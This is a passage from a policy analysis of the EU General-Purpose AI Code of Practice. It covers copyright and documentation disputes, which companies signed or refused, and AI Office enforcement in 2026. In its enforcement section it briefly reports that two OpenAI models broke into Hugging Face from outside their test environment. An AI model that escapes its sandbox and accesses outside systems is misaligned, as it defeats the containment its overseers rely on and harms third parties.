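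The Act does not mention copyright complaints to model providers. A complaints channel is a sensible part of a compliance policy because it can reveal rights reservations that a crawler missed, but a provider could probably satisfy Article 53(1)(c) without one. The complaints also concern breaches of the Code's own commitments, which makes their connection to the Act even less direct.

The search-engine clause does not support CCIA's claim, because it was never a requirement and it became milder between March and July. Some publishers fear that if they reserve their rights against AI training, they will lose visibility in a search engine run by the same company. The March draft "encouraged" signatories with search engines to make sure that respecting a reservation did not "negatively affect the findability" of the content. The July text still only encourages them, and only where respecting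 a reservation would "directly lead to adverse effects on the indexing" of the content. The clause does have the weakest legal basis of the three, since Article 53 contains no duty about search results.

CCIA did not list a more important change, which concerns infringing outputs. Under the March draft, signatories would have made "reasonable efforts" to mitigate the risk that a model memorised its training material so thoroughly that it "repeatedly" produced infringing outputs. The final text commits them to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent" outputs that reproduce training content in an infringing manner, and drops the word "repeatedly".

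The legal basis for this measure is debatable. Article 53(1)(c) covers EU copyright law in general, including rights reservations, and copying in outputs can infringe that law. But a policy "to comply" most naturally concerns the provider's own conduct, while this measure also applies when another company has built the model into its own product. The drafters chose a broad but not unreasonable reading.

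The July text also replaces other commitments to make an effort with firmer ones. In March, signatories only had to make reasonable efforts to exclude piracy sites from their crawling. Under the July text, they must exclude websites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers. News publishers had complained that the March draft relied on best efforts, and these changes go in the direction they wanted.

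The final Code also dropped one commitment, in providers' favour. The March draft would have had signatories make reasonable efforts to find out whether material crawled by others was collected in accordance with robots.txt. The final text merely notes that copyright law still applies to such material. The dropped commitment came from Measure 2.3 of the second draft, which Microsoft had asked the drafters to remove in February, arguing that it reversed the burden of proof. On balance, the chapter became stricter between March and July, but CCIA's examples don't reliably show where.

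### Other objections

The objections in the table below come from Microsoft's two filings, except the one on small firms, which came from CCIA. Microsoft is partly right about documentation. Annex XI covers the computing power used to train a model, but not the computing power used to run it, which providers would also have had to document under the third draft. Microsoft's complaint about having to report data points in "exact numbers" is weaker. The annex requires "the number of data points", and according to the more detailed part of Microsoft's April filing, the draft form called for only two significant figures.

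Microsoft also argued that the Act covers only "confirmed" incidents, but Article 55 does not use that word. The final Code requires a report even when a signatory suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. The annex again weakens Microsoft's position on system-level assessment, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe the system architecture where applicable.

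The drafters made their largest concession on performance indicators. They dropped every indicator from the third draft and, in the text on Digital Watch, told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They kept parts of some indicators as ordinary measures, such as the commitment to describe the copyright policy in a single document. Article 56 mentions indicators only "as appropriate", so leaving them out does not breach the Act, but the Code contains less here than the co-legislators had envisaged.

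| Subject | The Act's wording | Objection | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation detail | "the architecture and number of parameters"; "the number of data points"; resources "used to train the model" (Annex XI) | The form exposes trade secrets and covers items outside the Act | Signatories must still document every item on the form, but keep old versions for ten years from a model's release instead of its withdrawal |
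| Evaluators' qualifications | Evaluation "reflecting the state of the art"; nothing on credentials (Article 55) | Criteria such as a PhD favour one type of assessor | The listed qualifications are "indicative", and equivalent experience can replace a PhD |
| Near misses | "serious incidents" (Article 55) | Reporting should cover only confirmed incidents | No separate reports; incident reports include near-miss data that seem connected to the incident |
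| System-level assessment | Risks from "the use" of models (Article 55) | The Act regulates AI systems separately | Providers consider foreseeable system architecture and monitor models within their own systems |
| Harmful manipulation | Risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models (Article 3) | It depends on the finished product, and Article 5 already bans manipulative techniques | Still one of the four risks that every signatory must assess |
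| Performance indicators | "key performance indicators as appropriate" (Article 56) | Too prescriptive; Microsoft also opposed committing a fixed share of engineering hours | None |
| Small firms | Reporting reflects "size and capacity" (Article 56) | The co-legislators had rejected different treatment by size | Less detailed model reports, simpler governance and possible help from the AI Office |

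## Who signed the final Code and how it has been applied

The final text divided the trade groups. Bitkom, which had joined the April letter calling the third draft "still insufficient", now saw closer alignment with the Act, as did BSA, a lobby group for business-software companies. ITI, another technology trade group, left companies to judge the Code for themselves. CCIA still held that key measures went beyond the Act, while Voss and his fellow MEPs thought the Code narrowed the Act. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had taken part in the drafting, welcomed external evaluation, which CCIA had attacked from the start, in its blog post *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

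The model providers' own decisions are more informative, because these companies had to either apply the Code or find another way to comply.

### Signatures and refusals

The Commission announced about 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). In April 2026 the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only one chapter. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies plus xAI. The best known of the 21 are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

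The Commission does not explain on that page why the number fell. Companies may withdraw their signatures at any time, but a merger or closure could also take a name off the list. The five companies that Kroet named are all still listed. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not.

On 18 July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported. This is CCIA's claim in slightly stronger words. But Kaplan named no specific measure in the remarks Kroet quotes, so readers cannot check his claim against the Act as they can CCIA's examples. Kaplan also said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", which suggests Meta objected to more than the Code's legal basis.

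xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and refused the other two. In a post quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions "clearly" an over-reach. The trade groups' best example of a measure that went further than the Act was external evaluation, which is in the chapter that xAI accepted. Its objection to the copyright chapter is harder to assess, because it did not specify which provisions it meant or whether it was measuring them against the Act.

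Google signed with reservations. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had. It was still concerned about "departures from EU copyright law", steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. The copyright concern is close to a complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act, since Article 53 only requires a policy to comply with existing copyright law.

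OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's formal approval of the text. Its *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* called for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses, but did not claim that the Code exceeded the Act. OpenAI also said that it already published safety information about its models and brought outside experts into testing. Anthropic likewise described the Code's safety frameworks as building on its own policy for managing its models' risks. It mainly asked for flexibility, because companies were still working out how best to assess the risks the Code covers.

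Mistral committed before either of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Microsoft, which had argued against several measures in its filings to the German government, was cautious at first. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents (remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Smith also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

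These positions have been fairly stable. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the list of signatories and xAI had still signed only one chapter. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (July 2026) that it had "contributed to and endorsed" the Code.

A signature doesn't show that a company accepts the drafters' reading of the Act. Google signed while still complaining about copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI already did some of what the safety chapter asks for, so signing may have required little change from them, whether or not the Act required every measure. Meta's refusal doesn't show that the Code went beyond the Act either, since a company can reject a lawful measure because it dislikes it.

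The signatures are some evidence against CCIA's warning in December 2024 that, "without major improvements", adherence was "seriously at risk". But the drafters later dropped the performance indicators and added exceptions to external evaluation, and some companies might have refused the earlier text.

### What the adequacy assessment covered

The Commission and the AI Board each assessed the Code before providers could use it to demonstrate compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the Commission's opinion, the Commission concluded that the Code met the adequacy requirements in Article 56(6) and contributed to the proper application of the Act. The summary also links the safety chapter's testing and evaluation procedures to Articles 55(1) and 56(5). The Commission left room for later monitoring and changes.

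The Commission's assessment does not settle the charge of overreach. The test under Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a code that covered them all and added others could still pass. The assessment is therefore a better response to the MEPs who thought the Code too narrow than to CCIA, though the Commission was hardly neutral, since it had organised the drafting.

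The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in a note to clients, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, that adhering to the Code was not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, even after the Code passed the assessment.

### Whether signing became a disadvantage

CCIA predicted that a Code with extra measures would leave signatories worse off than competitors that did not sign. The Commission's published policy, however, mostly gives signatories the advantage.

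The European Commission promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would not fault signatories for violating the Act if they had not yet implemented every commitment. It would treat them as acting in good faith and help them reach full compliance. Lawyers at William Fry, cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, warned that this created a two-tier system that protected signatories while other providers faced immediate legal risk.

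They probably overstated the difference. The duties applied to everyone from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine any model provider, whether or not it had signed, until a year later. The promise did give some reassurance, and perhaps protection against later action over that first year.

Signatories may still face fewer requests for information after the grace period ends. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported an expectation that they would face smaller fines. Article 101 of the Act gives some basis for this, because it requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code when it sets a fine. But it does not guarantee a smaller fine, and a company that broke its commitments could hardly expect one.

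Signatories can also influence how the Code works in practice through a Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to help them apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs the group, and companies that have not signed the Code are not members.

Providers can also choose which chapters to sign, which limits the burden of signing. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to show compliance only for the duties that chapter covers. xAI, for example, has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. CCIA's argument would be stronger if providers had to accept or reject the Code as a whole, rather than being able to refuse the chapter they find most excessive.

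So the prediction has not held up well, although the evidence is limited. Only the companies know what the extra measures cost them, and some may have signed for reasons other than expected benefits. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If the Commission did pressure them, the signatures are weaker evidence that companies found the terms attractive. A better test would be to compare how the Commission treats Meta with how it treats Google or Microsoft now that it can enforce the rules.

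### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, although the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, sets out these powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures such as withdrawing a model from the market, and fine providers. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

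The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler wrote that supervision had been very cooperative until August, but that the Office now expected providers to have prepared by signing the Code "or complying with its three chapters another way".

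That phrase is Mätzler's, and it goes further than the Act, which does not oblige non-signatories to comply with the Code's chapters. If the AI Office reads the law as Mätzler suggests, it becomes harder for the Commission to argue that the Code is only voluntary guidance. But Mätzler may have been using the chapters as shorthand for the legal duties they cover.

Companies that signed the Code have still faced scrutiny from the AI Office. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. According to 高, Benifei, the MEP who had helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a corporate blog post" and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories,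 how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. The questions followed publicised incidents, so it is hard to tell from them whether the Commission would have treated a non-signatory more leniently or more strictly.

Most public pressure in these months was for tougher enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work. In November the think tank The Future Society, two other organisations, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full. They argued that the most demanding obligations relied on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needed the capacity to check these, including the results of evaluations.

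Their point applies to external evaluation, the measure at the centre of the dispute. In its July statement, OpenAI mentions work on third-party evaluation practices and a network of outside experts who test its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company carries out the Code, lists "consultation with internal and external experts" among the sources for its risk assessments, but consulting experts is not the same as having independent evaluators test a model. OpenAI does not say in the July statement whether independent evaluators tested a given model before release, as Appendix 3.5 requires, or whether it used one of the exceptions. Signatories have to justify a lack of external evaluators to the AI Office, so outsiders may not be able to tell which happened.

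The Commission is meanwhile developing the Code through interpretation. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to read the commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risk among staff. The study analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as lawyers do with legislation, and ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist. It considers proportionality and its advice is not binding, but such detailed advice on a subject that Article 55 leaves out could gradually raise what the AI Office regards as normal.

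A formal revision would give companies more of a choice, because the AI Office has said that it will invite signatories to sign any updated text. It has also said that it will review the Code at least every two years, which puts the first review no later than mid-2027. The European Commission's list of documents endorsed by the AI Board includes the 2025 assessment of the Code but no assessment of a revised version.

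A company that believed the Code went beyond the Act would find it difficult to challenge the Code itself in court, because the EU courts review acts that have legal effects and the Code is voluntary. A fine would be easier to contest. Article 101 allows fines for breaching the Act or obstructing the AI Office's requests and orders, but not for breaking the Code as such. If the Commission fined a provider for testing a model only in-house, it would have to show that Article 55 required outside evaluators in that case, even if the provider had signed the Code. The Court of Justice could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.
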